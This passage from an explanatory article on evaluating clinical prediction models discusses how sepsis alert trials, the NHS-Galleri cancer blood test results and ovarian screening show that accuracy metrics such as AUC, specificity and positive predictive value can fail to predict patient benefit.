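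The MetroHealth trial suggests that an alert can be useful even when the model behind it has a low AUC. The first Epic model did poorly in most outside tests, but in this trial its alert reached a pharmacist who could speed up the antibiotics. A more accurate model would have achieved less if nobody had acted on its alerts.

The benefit of an alert also depends on what doctors already know. Of the 843 sepsis cases that the first model caught at Michigan, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find one of them. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm for these patients and harmless for those already being treated, r averages about 11 across all 843, and the alert is worth having because r is above the break-even value of 7.3. If the ratio for the 183 patients were 30 instead, r would average 6.5 and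 the hospital would be better off without the alert, even though sensitivity and positive predictive value would be the same.

### NHS-Galleri

Galleri is a blood test that looks for signals from more than 50 types of cancer. Its maker, GRAIL, designed it to raise very few false alarms. In the NHS-Galleri trial, researchers took blood from about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England once a year for three years and tested the samples from half of them. They expected 20% fewer diagnoses of stage 3 and 4 cancer in the tested group.

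Galleri achieved the accuracy its designers had aimed for. EMJ's *Multi-Cancer Early Detection Screening Trial Results* reports a specificity of 99.55% and a positive predictive value of 52%. Sensitivity was much lower, with about a third of people with cancer testing positive, according to Gibbs (2026) in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*. These figures imply that about 1.4% of the people tested had cancer. At that rate, 10,000 tests would find 48 cancers, miss 96 and raise 44 false alarms.

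The trial did not meet its main goal. *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), which summarises the September 2026 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that stage 3 and 4 diagnoses were 3% more common in the tested group and stage 4 diagnoses alone were 14% less common. Neither difference was statistically significant. CLP's *Galleri Multi-Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses* reports larger falls in stage 4 cancer in later rounds of testing, 22% in the second and 26% in the third, for 12 types of cancer chosen in advance. A benefit that grows with each round is plausible, because the first round also finds advanced cancers that were already there, but the results by round are weaker evidence than meeting the main goal would have been.

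A forecast made before the trial's results was too optimistic. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* used English cancer registry data to estimate that three rounds of screening would reduce late-stage cancer by 6% to 23% and deaths from cancer over five years by 6% to 9%. The trial was too small to measure deaths.

The specificity predicted how many people without cancer would need further tests. The extra work was still noticeable. Waits for a cancer diagnosis became somewhat longer in the participating English regions than in the others, and epocrates describes the delays as modest. Specificity could not predict whether finding the 48 cancers would help the people who had them.

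That uncertainty also affects the choice of specificity. Lowering it to 98% would add about 153 false alarms per 10,000 tests. If a missed cancer were 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary work-up, finding four of the 96 cancers still missed would justify this, so 99.55% looks too strict. But if earlier detection changes little for most of these cancers, r is far below 50 and the extra false alarms are not justified.

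Experts have drawn different conclusions from the results. The journal's editorial gave an "unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. An advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration supported the test despite open questions, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *FDA-Beratungsgremium unterstützt Galleri-Bluttest zur Krebsfrüherkennung trotz offener Fragen* (2026). McGill Office for Science and Society's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* reports that the panel was split and that one member changed his vote twice. The two verdicts can both be reasonable, because allowing a company to sell a test is a different decision from offering it to a whole population.

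Screening can reduce stage 4 cancers without reducing deaths. In the large British trial of ovarian cancer screening, the blood tests and scans easily met the target of at most ten operations per cancer and cut stage 4 diagnoses by about a quarter. But in 2021, after about 16 years of follow-up, Menon and colleagues reported that about 0.6% of women had died of the disease in both the screened and unscreened groups.

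### Why so few studies test metrics against outcomes

The most direct test of a metric would be to have some hospitals choose a model by one metric and others by another, then compare patient outcomes. The difference would usually be too small to detect. In the running example at r = 50, choosing by net benefit gives model B, with 70% specificity, and choosing by F1 gives model A, with 90%. B catches 150 more of the 500 patients with the outcome. If flagging these patients prevents the outcome in one in ten of them, 455 of every 10,000 patients would have the outcome with B and 470 with A. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

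Ordinary hospital records are no substitute, because treatment changes the outcomes that the metrics count. Suppose a hospital treats everyone model B puts in the high group. Each patient the treatment saves then looks like a false alarm in the records.

| Flagged patients whose poor outcome the treatment prevents | None | 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor outcomes among flagged patients | 450 | 270 | 0 |
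| Poor outcomes among unflagged patients | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 84% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 13.6% | 8.2% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

More effective treatment makes the model's performance look worse. A hospital that recalibrated or replaced the model based on these records could stop flagging the patients who benefit from being flagged.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The usual research definition of sepsis requires orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient who was never septic may meet the definition, and the false alarm is then counted as a true positive. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, since the new model was already sending alerts at all four health systems. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the model was introduced,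 which suggests that the effect was small. The hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study avoided the problem by running the model without alerting staff.

A silent period gives a fair estimate of sensitivity, specificity and net benefit, but it can't show how staff will respond to alerts. A hospital can measure that by then switching the alerts on for a random half of its patients or wards, as MetroHealth did with its emergency patients. The half without alerts also provides data on what happens when nobody acts on the predictions, which the hospital needs if it wants to recalibrate the model later.
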